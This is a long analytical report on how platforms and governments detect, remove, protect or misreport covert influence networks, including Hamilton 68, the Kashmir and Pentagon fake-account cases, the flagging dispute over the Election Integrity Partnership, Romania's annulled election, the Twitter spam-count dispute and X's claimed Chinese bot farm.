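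The fact sheet also says that the team did not individually review or verify all the accounts. However, the original methodology said that the team had manually reviewed the final list, and gave this as one reason to trust the 98% figure. Both statements can be true if the review was only a quick search for obvious mistakes. In that case, the 98% rested mostly on scores that measured closeness to pro-Russian accounts, and many people with similar opinions would also score as close to those accounts.

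The makers have a partial defence on one hashtag, #ReleaseTheMemo, which backed the release of a Republican memo about surveillance. Accounts that Twitter later identified as part of foreign operations had used it more than 5,000 times. But the Alliance itself concluded at the time that Russian-linked accounts were probably "a very, very small percentage" of the activity. The evidence supports foreign participation in the campaign but not the popular claim that Russian bots were behind it.

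Twitter could have corrected the record years earlier. Roth proposed giving the Alliance an ultimatum to publish the list or have Twitter publish it, but colleagues advised caution about criticising the project publicly. According to Taibbi, company spokespeople warned reporters privately, with little effect. Twitter's June 2019 post did not name Hamilton 68, but it said that looking for accounts similar to known operators often catches "legitimate voices who share a particular political viewpoint". Twitter had an interest in discouraging outside research on its bots, but its criticism fits this case well.

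### Testing whether Russian bots fell silent

People still make claims about Russian bots from data that do not measure them. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers run by the Russian technology company Yandex. X users soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Germany's far-right AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. DiResta (2026) reports in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, promoted the idea. Others said that social media felt more pleasant.

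The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic, showing that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, from Graphika, a company that maps online communities, explains that this traffic comes mostly from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. Cloudflare calls such programs "verified bots" because it knows who operates them, so they are nearly the opposite of covert accounts. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine*, an article from the German research centre CeMAS, attributes the claim's spread to confusion over the word "bot" and wishful thinking.

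Graphika compared activity before and after the strikes in the communities named in the posts. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, compared with 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. This 4% drop was well within the normal range, as the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% during the previous 11 weeks. A Czech member of the European Parliament had shared a chart, with no platform or source listed, showing falls of 30% and then 56%. Graphika found that none of the communities had lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

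This refutes the claim of a collapse, but such totals would not reveal a small number of accounts going silent. If 50 average accounts in the AfD communities had stopped posting, the total would have fallen by about 5%, which is normal from week to week. A more direct test is to watch networks that researchers already believe are Russian. In *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, Vivdych (2026) reported for the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press that LetsData, a disinformation monitor, had done this and found that the networks kept their usual weekly rhythm. This depends on LetsData having identified the networks correctly. Still, a Ukrainian outlet had little reason to want this result, and the two checks used different methods and neither found the effect.

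### After the data sharing ended

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, the day after it released the midterm data. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta describes this as the company's first public takedown in years. Under the old arrangement, researchers could have examined what the other 199,800 accounts did, whether anything besides X's technical evidence pointed to China, and whether anyone read the posts. DiResta stresses that an operation's size is evidence of effort, not of impact. She has a stake in the argument because she used to do the analyses she wants to see again, but the midterm data support her on this point.

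The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had regularly checked Twitter's and Facebook's takedowns as an outside group, shrank in 2024. According to a Platformer newsletter report, reposted on the AoIR mailing list as *Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they had colluded with the federal government to censor speech. DiResta replies that the platforms made their own decisions. By June 2024 only three staff remained, according to MDWiki's *Stanford Internet Observatory*, although Stanford planned to continue the work on child safety, a journal and a conference. Other teams can still study influence operations.

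Article 40 of the EU's DSA offers a partial replacement by giving researchers access to platforms' public data and, under stricter conditions, to internal data. Holnburger writes that the procedure is slow and suits planned research projects, and that platforms often refuse applications. Internal data could in principle show whether a platform's measures against covert accounts work, which the old datasets of removed accounts could not. But a researcher who needs to check a viral claim within a few days, as in the Yandex case, has to use data already at hand.

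Outsiders can still find some networks from public posts. In October 2026, Graphika's *The #Americans* described three sets of accounts on X that it linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation, and to other inauthentic pro-China accounts. Some posed as American voters. Most of the engagement with each set came from accounts within it. One clue was full-width punctuation, which people often produce when they type English on a Chinese-language keyboard. Many genuine Chinese Americans would produce it too, so it is weak evidence without other clues, such as a history of attacking the same Chinese dissidents. One of the accounts had more than 200,000 followers and had formerly posted about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether the operators had bought it, hijacked it or obtained it some other way, but X might be able to tell from its login records.

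## Cases in which a government shaped enforcement

Governments send platforms leads about covert networks, but they can also arrest a platform's staff or block its service. Some have used that power to get accounts removed. Others have run covert accounts that platforms knew about and left alone, sometimes without being asked to. A government can also decide what counts as manipulation and act on its own finding.

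Most of what the public knows about government influence on enforcement comes from leaks, lawsuits, and documents that a new owner or a new administration chose to publish. These cases show that governments influence enforcement, but not how often. Cases come to light only when someone involved is angry enough to talk, and there is nothing to leak about a network that investigators decided not to look into.

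### The Indian army's accounts in Kashmir

Around the end of 2020, Facebook's investigators found hundreds of fake accounts posing as residents of Kashmir, the Muslim-majority region that India and Pakistan both claim. The accounts praised the Indian army's crackdown there and accused Kashmiri journalists of sedition. Joseph Menn and Gerry Shih reported the story in The Washington Post in September 2023.

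Different accounts posted in bursts and used similar words, which a patriotic movement could also have done. But the technical data of some accounts overlapped, and the location data of others led to an army building. The investigators concluded that the Chinar Corps, the army's main force in the Kashmir Valley, ran the network.

Facebook staff spent a couple of months mapping the Indian army's network of accounts and then told the company's India office that they wanted to delete it. Executives there objected that this would antagonise the government over territory it controlled, and that they could go to prison for treason. The Post describes no request from the Indian government to spare the accounts, but the government's treatment of Twitter had made Facebook afraid to remove them. In 2021, during a dispute over tweets by protesting farmers that Twitter would not remove, officials sent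 police to the home of Twitter's India head and anti-terrorism units to two of its offices. Two former Facebook executives believed that their colleagues' fears were genuine, although the government never took legal action against those colleagues.

The investigators passed their findings to Twitter and hoped it would act first. Twitter replied that it was having technical problems. Former employees said it held back because it had promised investors growth that it could find only in India, and because it feared for its staff there. The deadlock ended when Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's global affairs, sided with the investigators. Facebook removed the network on 28 January 2022, after a delay of about a year, and Twitter removed its part in March.

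In 2019, Gleicher wrote that Facebook would remove everything connected to a government's covert operation and say so immediately. It handled the Chinar Corps removal differently. Facebook took down the corps' official pages along with the fakes, but reinstated the official pages after the army complained in public. India executives also asked the company not to disclose the takedown. Clegg and the chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, agreed and had the policy changed to allow silence when disclosure would endanger employees. Meta's next threat report listed networks aimed at users in seven countries and did not mention India.

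Withholding a takedown from Meta's public reports is easy to defend when it keeps people out of prison. But nobody can then use the reports to compare countries, because the countries most likely to be missing are those whose governments frighten Meta's staff. Meta could publish the number of takedowns it has withheld without naming the countries, which would at least show readers how large the gap is.

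The evidence for the network and its removal is good. An employee who worked on the case and three others involved in it confirmed the internal dispute. Most sources spoke anonymously, but Facebook did not contest their account. A security official recently based in Kashmir confirmed that the network existed. In 2022, before the story came out, the Indian news site The Wire reported that Facebook and Instagram had suspended the Chinar Corps' official accounts on 28 January and restored them on 9 February. It added that the Indian Express had attributed the suspension to "co-ordinated inauthentic behaviour".

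Attribution is harder for outsiders to check. Twitter gave researchers its data on the accounts without naming an operator. The Stanford team found that the content fitted the Chinar Corps' aims but, as Kashmir Times' *How Army's Chinar Corps Ran Fake Accounts in Kashmir* notes, could not establish a conclusive link. The location data that would settle the matter is known only from employees' descriptions, and Facebook says it did not preserve the fake accounts on its platform. The army came close to an admission when, according to the Post, it defended the fake accounts in private meetings with both companies as necessary to counter Pakistani disinformation.

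The delay harmed people the accounts attacked. Two anonymous Twitter accounts, @KashmirTraitors and @KashmirTraitor1, named independent journalists and disclosed their personal information. Qazi Shibli, who runs the Kashmiriyat, said that colleagues left because of the attacks and that sources stopped talking to him. The police had also raided his home and jailed him repeatedly, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the accounts did.

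Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's work against extremism until 2021, told the Post that investigators with limited time who expect political trouble over one country may choose to work on a less sensitive one, such as Azerbaijan. This would lower recall in India by an amount that nobody can calculate, but it would not appear in any measure of false positives, since every network they removed in Azerbaijan could be real.

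An earlier Indian case is weaker evidence of government influence. In late 2019, Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist, tried to remove a network that she said included the page of a member of parliament from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. She blamed the delay in removing it on the company's special handling of politicians. Facebook later said that it had taken down many of the accounts but could not establish that the politician's page was connected to them.

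### The US military's accounts

In July 2017 Nathaniel Kahler, an official working with US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, emailed Twitter a spreadsheet of 52 Arabic-language accounts. Some had stopped showing up under hashtags, and he suspected that Twitter had flagged them as bots. He asked the company to "whitelist" them. The same day, Twitter staff gave the accounts a tag that protected them from automated spam and abuse flags. Fang reported this in *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign* (The Intercept, December 2022), using Twitter's emails and internal logs.

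At that point the request may have been a fair attempt to correct false positives. A former Twitter employee told Fang that a system built to catch terrorist groups was flagging military accounts because they often engaged with extremists. Kahler also promised that every account would disclose that it belonged to the US government. Some later deleted that disclosure and posed as ordinary users. One of them, @mktashif, replaced its CENTCOM affiliation with a claim to be an unbiased source dedicated to serving Iraqis and Arabs, and began using what looked like an AI-generated face as its profile picture.

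Twitter's executives knew something was wrong by May 2020, when a vice president sent a Pentagon lawyer a list of additional accounts that the company had found itself and that "may violate our Rules". Many accounts stayed up for at least another year. When Fang checked in December 2022, the remaining accounts on Kahler's list still had the protective tag.

Facebook had found the military's accounts too, and in summer 2020 its executives told the Pentagon that the accounts were easy to identify and broke Facebook's rules. By then some of them were spreading doubt about Chinese Covid-19 vaccines. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, a June 2024 Reuters investigation, traced the campaign from the Philippines to Central Asia and the Middle East, where posts told Muslims that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. The military told Facebook that many of its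 fake accounts were for counterterrorism and asked the company not to take them down. It promised to stop the Covid posts, and Facebook left some accounts up.

The posts continued, and early in 2021 Facebook officials complained to President Joe Biden's new National Security Council. That spring the council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging, but Reuters found that deceptive posts about Covid ran into the summer.

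Facebook told the people running the fake accounts how visible they were before removing them, a courtesy it would not have extended to an Iranian operator. An email from Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, allows a more generous reading. He wrote that, according to Facebook, the Pentagon had shown "a strong desire to work with us to remove the activity" but would give further details only in a classified setting. The emails Fang saw don't record what the two companies and the Pentagon then discussed, so the public can't tell whether the companies were negotiating an orderly removal or agreeing to wait.

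In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and shared part of the data with outside researchers. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) analysed 299,566 tweets from 146 Twitter accounts, along with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 Pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to an open US government messaging programme. The rest used invented personas and sham news outlets to criticise Russia, China and Iran. Three of the four covert groups showed clear signs of automation or tight coordination, such as posting almost only in the first second of a minute.

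Neither company named an operator at first. Twitter listed the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, and Meta named only the United States. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory could not determine how the open and covert accounts were related, though one account posing as an Iraqi had earlier said it worked for the US military. In November 2022, Meta's threat report linked the part of the network on its platforms to people associated with the US military. Meta has never published a similar attribution for the Chinar Corps.

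The accounts had little influence. Their average tweet received 0.49 likes, compared with about 55 for the Follow Back Resistance accounts of 2022. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their military connection.

This case is the best documented of the four because its sources are independent of each other. The platforms released data, Twitter's emails show what its staff knew, and a senior Defense Department official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. The sources also have weaknesses. Fang had three days with the Twitter files, a lawyer ran his searches, and Elon Musk had opened the files to expose the previous management's mistakes. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts by matching them to former officials' descriptions, a method that could include genuine Filipinos who distrusted China. X then removed the accounts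 based on activity patterns and its internal data, so they were not identified by their opinions alone.

X apparently had the evidence to remove those accounts years earlier. Most were created in summer 2020, and X removed them only after a reporter asked about them in 2024. Favouritism is one possible explanation, but platforms also miss many networks that nobody is protecting.

The military later found ways to reach people without breaking the rule against fake accounts. After *Unheard Voice*, the Pentagon reviewed its secret online operations. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes seven newer news sites that seem to be linked to the Pentagon. They publish in languages from Farsi to Korean, and General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor behind the military's earlier sites, runs Google ads for all of them. The sites' main X accounts drew more than 67 million views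 that were apparently bought, with no visible network of fake supporters.

One site, Entorno Diario, covered Latin America, and about 70% of its recovered articles mentioned China. DiResta found one major factual error in a sample of 42 articles. The site slanted its coverage by choosing and arranging true stories, as when an article tied a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital nearer the scene. Google and Meta can ask for a disclaimer on ads for this kind of content, and Meta flagged several for lacking one. But a detector trained to find fake accounts would miss this slant because it doesn't depend on fake accounts.

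### Orders to remove

Governments that want accounts removed often act openly, because they can make the request a legal order. According to the Post, Twitter agreed the day before Turkey's May 2023 election to ban accounts at the government's direction, including that of Cevheri Güven, an investigative journalist critical of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Late in 2026, France's media regulator, Arcom, formally required Meta, Telegram and X to block access in France to the accounts of Russian media and figures under EU sanctions. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that the platforms had either not answered earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money.

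The French order is public, rests on a published sanctions list and allows the platforms to challenge it. People can therefore dispute its grounds, which they could not do when Facebook said nothing about Kashmir. But neither order depends on whether the accounts deceived anyone about who was speaking. If a platform counted such removals as action against manipulation, its figures would combine accounts removed for deception with accounts removed because a government ordered it.

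### The American dispute over flagging

In the United States, officials have been accused of using an intermediary to ask platforms to remove lawful speech. The alleged intermediary is the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), a group of research organisations led by the Stanford Internet Observatory that tracked rumours about the 2020 election. It took tips from election officials, civil society groups and the Global Engagement Center (GEC), a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, and reported some posts to platforms.

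In November 2023, a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan published a report that called this a federal censorship operation. In August 2026, Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, released documents that she said confirmed it. She argued that the Global Engagement Center (GEC) could not legally target Americans' political speech, so it "outsourced" the work to university labs, whose reports then went to the platforms.

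In *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, DiResta (2026) replies with the EIP's own records. She helped lead the project and spent three years under subpoena and in court over it, so she is defending herself. But readers can check her counts against the underlying tickets, which the House committee published in 2023.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Tickets that the EIP handled within its scope | 639 |
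| Tickets from the GEC | 15 |
| GEC tickets that name a foreign state outlet or proxy | 13 |
| GEC tickets that the EIP raised with platforms | 9 |

The Global Engagement Center's (GEC) tickets were about 2.3% of the Election Integrity Partnership's (EIP) total, and the GEC did not request removal in any of them. Platforms took no detectable action on 65% of the links the EIP reported, labelled 21%, removed 13% and put a warning screen or similar barrier on 1%. Most removals were of phishing and fake official accounts. The 65% figure is an upper limit on inaction, because outsiders can't see when a platform shows a post to fewer people.

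Rogers's main example is a ticket about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees prepared for a disputed election. The GEC analyst wrote that they could not investigate further because Americans might be involved, but that foreign media might well amplify the material. Rogers takes this as proof that the GEC passed domestic speech to a body free to pursue it. The comment can be read that way, but it also shows the analyst stopping at the legal limit. Three days later, the same analyst reported that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, had picked up the story.

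Rogers also cited nearly half a million tweets that the EIP "tracked" on this subject. That figure, 475,581, comes from a count made after the election of how widely the story had spread, and does not measure removals. The GEC did not send those tweets to the EIP, and the EIP did not send them to Twitter.

*The X -“Nothing Burger” - Files* (Blum, 2026), a critical commentary, describes a sweeping search through years of the GEC's emails. The administration had searched for more than a year. People with that access and a strong motive published a handful of tickets that were already public. This suggests that the emails contain nothing much worse, though they would not record phone calls.

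The wider accusation of government pressure has better support than the one about the GEC. A Senate Commerce Committee document accuses CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, of pressuring platforms over protected speech and then handing its flagging to third parties. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House committee in August 2024 that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove Covid-19 posts, including jokes, though he said the decisions were Meta's own. His letter is a first-hand account, but it came from a company that by then wanted good relations with Republicans, and it concerns what posts said rather than whether accounts were fake.

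The courts have not resolved whether this was unlawful. In *Missouri v. Biden*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials, and in 2023 a district judge, Terry Doughty, largely sided with them. The Fifth Circuit appeals court kept his order against some agencies but dropped the State Department, finding no sign that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship. In June 2024 the Supreme Court, hearing the case as *Murthy v. Missouri*, ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown a link between the officials' conduct and a likely future injury to themselves. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. DiResta (2026), one of the defendants in a separate suit against the EIP's researchers, reports in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that Doughty dismissed that suit for lack of standing on 1 July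 2026.

Plaintiffs keep failing at the same point because it is hard to establish what a platform would have done without the tip. If Twitter removed a phishing account that the EIP had reported, it might well have found the account anyway. A project could measure how much its tips mattered, whoever submitted them, by sending platforms a random half, holding back the rest, and comparing what happened to each. The comparison would not show whether a platform complied out of conviction or fear. Judging that requires knowing what the government could do to a platform that refused. The GEC had no power to punish anyone, while the White House could back changes to the laws that protect platforms from lawsuits, and India's government had already sent police.

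Because of the dispute, fewer people are looking for foreign networks. Congress let the GEC's mandate lapse in December 2024, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed what remained of the GEC that April. Stanford spent more than a million dollars answering investigations and lawsuits. These changes removed one way for officials to pressure platforms, and also a source of leads about networks like the Iranian one behind threatening emails to American voters in 2020. A civil rights group had reported those emails to the EIP.

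Few people on either side object to removing fake foreign accounts. When X announced its takedown of suspected Chinese accounts in August 2026, Rogers praised it as a move towards "counterspeech and exposure", and that week a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate coordinated influence campaigns. The two sides disagree over what officials may do when a foreign network and a domestic movement are spreading the same claim, which was the problem the GEC analyst faced in 2020.

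### Romania's annulled election

Romania's authorities went further than asking a platform to act when the Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the runoff. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, had won the first round with about 23% of the vote. The president, Klaus Iohannis, had just declassified intelligence summaries that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu. According to the summaries, about 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, and an influencer campaign resembled one that Russia had run in Ukraine.

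In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party had hired an agency to commission videos that described the qualities of a good president without naming a candidate. Many viewers thought the videos were about Georgescu, and comments under them promoted him. The party denied intending to help him, and the agency said that someone had altered its hashtag.

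The user who had made the payments was Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian with a background in cryptocurrency. Police detained him in March 2025 on suspicion of corrupting voters, which he denied. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that his office had also found a Russian campaign to influence Romanians. The discovery about the Liberals does not rule out a Russian role, since Russian and Romanian money could both have been involved. But it removes one of the clearest public parallels to a Russian operation, and the summaries gave outsiders little data to test the rest.

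In December 2024, TikTok reported removing a network of about 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and AUR, a far-right party. This supports the claim of inauthentic activity, but it does not identify a foreign sponsor or show how many votes the bought engagement changed.

The court based its ruling on undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology to favour one candidate, neither of which requires a foreign sponsor. By that standard, the Liberals' influencer campaign is also a problem, because viewers did not know that a party had paid for it. So are many ordinary campaigns that hire influencers without disclosing it. The court's standard is closer to TikTok's ban on secret coordination than to Meta's rule about fake accounts.

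A platform that removes the wrong accounts can restore them. Romania discarded more than nine million votes and later barred Georgescu from the repeat election, so a mistake there would have done far more harm and been much harder to undo. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election based only on classified intelligence.

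## Cases in which an owner or business interest shaped enforcement

A platform's commercial interests can influence which networks its investigators pursue, which ones it removes and which ones it announces. Facebook's handling of cases in Honduras, Azerbaijan and India shows the influence on investigations and removals. Twitter's buyer and seller later disputed how many of its accounts were spam, with billions of dollars at stake for each. The influence on announcements is easiest to see after the sale, at X, whose owner also builds data centers.

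### Fake supporters for a president

Sophie Zhang, the Facebook data scientist who tried to remove the Indian network, joined the company in 2018 to work on fake engagement. Facebook dismissed her in September 2020, citing poor performance. On her last day she posted a long memo to colleagues, and BuzzFeed News reported on it that month. The Guardian published a fuller account in April 2021, based on interviews and internal documents.

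In August 2018 Zhang reported that Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Honduras, was receiving large amounts of fake engagement. The operators used a gap in Facebook's rules, which limited a person to one personal profile but allowed them to run any number of Pages, which are meant for businesses and public figures. Pages can like and comment on posts, so the operators gave hundreds of them people's names and photographs. According to The Guardian, about 59,100 users liked Hernández's posts during six weeks in mid-2018, and 78% of them were not real people. An administrator of the president's Page controlled hundreds of the fake Pages.

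Facebook removed the network in July 2019, about eleven months after Zhang's report. It said it had removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages for CIB, which it linked to people who managed social media for the Honduran government. Zhang wrote that similar activity was still going on a year later.

In Azerbaijan, Zhang found thousands of Pages that posted abuse under the posts of opposition figures and independent media, and praise for the ruling party. The Guardian counted about 2.1 million harassing comments in 90 days. Zhang reported the network in 2019, and Facebook removed it in October 2020, linking it to the ruling party's youth wing. Brian Fishman, the former Facebook manager, gave Azerbaijan as an example of a country that investigators might choose because it was less sensitive than India. Zhang's experience suggests that low political risk did not make Azerbaijan a priority.

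The delays came mostly from how Facebook set its priorities. In messages quoted by The Guardian, Guy Rosen, the vice-president of integrity, told Zhang that the company faced hundreds or thousands of types of abuse. He wanted staff to start with the most important countries and problems. The teams that investigated covert networks prioritized the United States, western Europe and foreign adversaries such as Russia and Iran. Zhang also wrote that a problem became more urgent once the New York Times or the Washington Post covered it. The Guardian found that Facebook acted quickly in Poland, Taiwan and South Korea, and slowly or not at all in Afghanistan, Mexico and much of Latin America.

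Facebook said it "fundamentally" disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities. By then it had removed more than 100 CIB networks, about half of them domestic operations, including some in Latin America and Asia. Rosen replied publicly in 2020 that Zhang was describing fake likes, which software routinely removed and which were not among the most urgent threats.

The reply is partly persuasive, because a team with more leads than staff must delay some of them, and a fake like probably does less harm than a fake news outlet. But Facebook itself classed the Honduran network as CIB when removing it, and the Azerbaijani network mainly posted abuse. The count of 100 takedowns also does not address her complaint about how long particular countries waited.

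Zhang was a dismissed employee with a grievance, but Facebook later publicly confirmed that both networks existed and who was connected to them. She did not allege a plot to protect Hernández, and in her memo she attributed many of the company's failures to haphazard accidents. Still, Facebook's priorities had a commercial side, since it earned most of its money in rich countries, and the American press and Congress could hurt it far more than Honduran voters could.

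The Indian case is different because Facebook's staff had already decided to act. In December 2019 Zhang found four networks that produced fake engagement for politicians, two for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and two for the opposition Congress party. Staff agreed to lock the accounts until the owners verified their identities. They locked three of the networks but stopped at the fourth, which had about 50 accounts, when someone noticed that one account apparently belonged to a BJP member of parliament or his staff. Facebook had tagged that account as a government partner and given it extra protection against enforcement. Zhang asked for a decision several times and did not get one.

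Simple favouritism towards the party does not explain the outcome, since Facebook did act against the other pro-BJP network. The politician's apparent involvement seems to have mattered more. Requiring extra review for politicians can be a reasonable safeguard against wrongly silencing them, but in this case it gave the most protection to the person with the most to gain from the fake accounts. Facebook could not confirm the politician's connection, and later said that a specialist team was monitoring the accounts it had left up.

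### How many Twitter accounts were spam

In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. Technology shares then fell, and in May he said the deal was "on hold" until Twitter could support its estimate that fewer than 5% of its users were false or spam accounts. He tried to withdraw in July, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

Musk and Twitter both had reasons to want a particular answer. A serious misstatement by Twitter might have let Musk leave the deal or lower the price. Twitter sold advertising based on the size of its audience and wanted the sale to go through.

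The two sides were also measuring different things. Twitter's estimate covered "monetizable daily active users", the people who logged in on a given day and could be shown ads. Twitter removed suspected spam accounts before counting, so its figure covered only the spam it had missed. Parag Agrawal, then the chief executive, said reviewers checked thousands of randomly chosen accounts each quarter, with access to private data such as internet addresses and phone numbers. Musk's lawyers complained that 100 accounts a day was a tiny share of the total, but that comes to about 9,000 a quarter, which gives a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point for a share near 5%. Reviewers' mistakes could have been a larger problem, and outsiders had no way to check for them.

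| Estimate in 2022 | Accounts covered | How accounts were judged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Daily users who could be shown ads | Human reviewers with private data | Under 5% |
| Musk's counterclaim | Visibly active accounts, first week of July | Botometer | About 33% |
| Musk's counterclaim | Daily users who could be shown ads | Estimated from the Botometer result | At least 10% |
| Cyabra, hired by Musk | Twitter's users | Its own software | 11% |
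| CounterAction, hired by Musk | Twitter's users | Its own method | 5.3% |

The last two figures became public when Twitter's lawyer cited them at a hearing in September. Neither came close to a third.

Measuring a different population can by itself produce much of the gap. Suppose 5% of daily users are spam accounts. Most genuine users only read, so perhaps 20% of them post on a given day, compared with 80% of spam accounts. Out of 1,000 daily users, 40 spam accounts and 190 genuine ones would post, so spam would make up 17% of the visible accounts. Both figures are correct, since 5% is the spam share of all daily users and 17% is the spam share of those who post.

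Twitter counted false or spam accounts, whereas Botometer tested for automation, so a person paid to post scams by hand would belong only in Twitter's count.

The threshold also affects the result. A generous threshold that caught 80% of the spam accounts in the example and wrongly flagged 20% of the genuine ones would flag 32 of the 40 and 38 of the 190. That is 70 of 230 visible accounts, or 30%, although the true share of spam among daily users is still 5%. These rates are invented, but Botometer has produced larger swings, such as from 9.9% to 52% among followers of German parties. Kai-Cheng Yang, one of Botometer's developers, told the BBC that the counterclaim did not give its threshold, so the 33% meant nothing to him.

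Twitter replied in court that Musk had put the wrong data through a tool whose standards differed from Twitter's, and that earlier in the year the tool had rated Musk's own account as highly likely to be a bot. The objection about data and standards was the stronger one. The rating of Musk's account was a fair example of a false positive, but one error on a famous and very unusual account is weak evidence of the tool's error rate on other accounts.

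Musk also had a reasonable point about Twitter's figure. In a whistleblower complaint made public in August 2022, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, argued that executives had little incentive to count spam outside monetizable users. Even an honest figure of under 5% could therefore lead readers to underestimate how much spam they would see on the site.

The court never ruled on the number. Musk completed the purchase in October at the original price, and within months he ended the free data access that Botometer depended on. Each side's interest shaped its choice of population, definition and threshold for the number it published, but the dispute did not itself cause any account to be removed or spared.

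### X's bot farm and the data centers

On 27 August 2026 X announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said that 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in the United States in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". These accounts posted that data centers raise household electricity bills and strain the grid, and shared cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. X did not name any accounts or operators. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X also gave no evidence of the ties to China and no figures for engagement or reach, but TechRadar's headline said that the accounts had posted to "thousands of followers".

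Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, checked X's claim that Chinese bots had fuelled the backlash against data centres and called the episode a "non-story". The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes his method, relying on an interview he gave to Business Insider. X's screenshots showed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", which refers to the auctions that secure future electricity supply. Clemson keeps data from accounts that X has suspended, and a search for the hashtag returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and most of the posts were links, including some to genuine local news.

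His search may have found as few as 30% of the 200 accounts, and those are unlikely to be typical of the rest. He found them through a hashtag in screenshots that X had selected, and accounts that used other hashtags or survived longer could have had more followers. Some people may also have seen the posts without engaging with them, though zero engagement makes a large audience very unlikely. X could settle the question by publishing the view counts for all 200 accounts.

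Linvill accepts that some influence operations have an effect, and his method can detect it. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), he and his colleague Patrick Warren describe 11 invented stories that a Russian campaign spread about Volodymyr Zelensky. In the week after each story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelensky on X.

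Other evidence supports X's claim that the accounts were fake. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people using ChatGPT from China were creating posts against American data centers, in an operation it called Data Center Bandwagon. At least two of the images X published had appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), and Linvill considers the two sets clearly connected. OpenAI also had evidence separate from anything X could observe, because it could see that the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location. DiResta writes that OpenAI traced them to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. This attribution is more specific than X's, but it does not show that Beijing ordered the campaign.

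OpenAI also told readers that the campaign had achieved little, giving it the lowest rating on a scale of impact, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told reporters that the operation had tried to interfere in a debate that "existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). X, by contrast, published a large number but did not report the reach.

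### How the number was used

Politicians and developers had blamed China for opposition to data centers months before X's announcement. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that places where companies wanted to build were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind a huge project in Utah, made similar claims. Fortune (2026) reported that neither offered concrete evidence. Linvill told NPR in June that his group had not found much (Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). That month the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence, and Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*.

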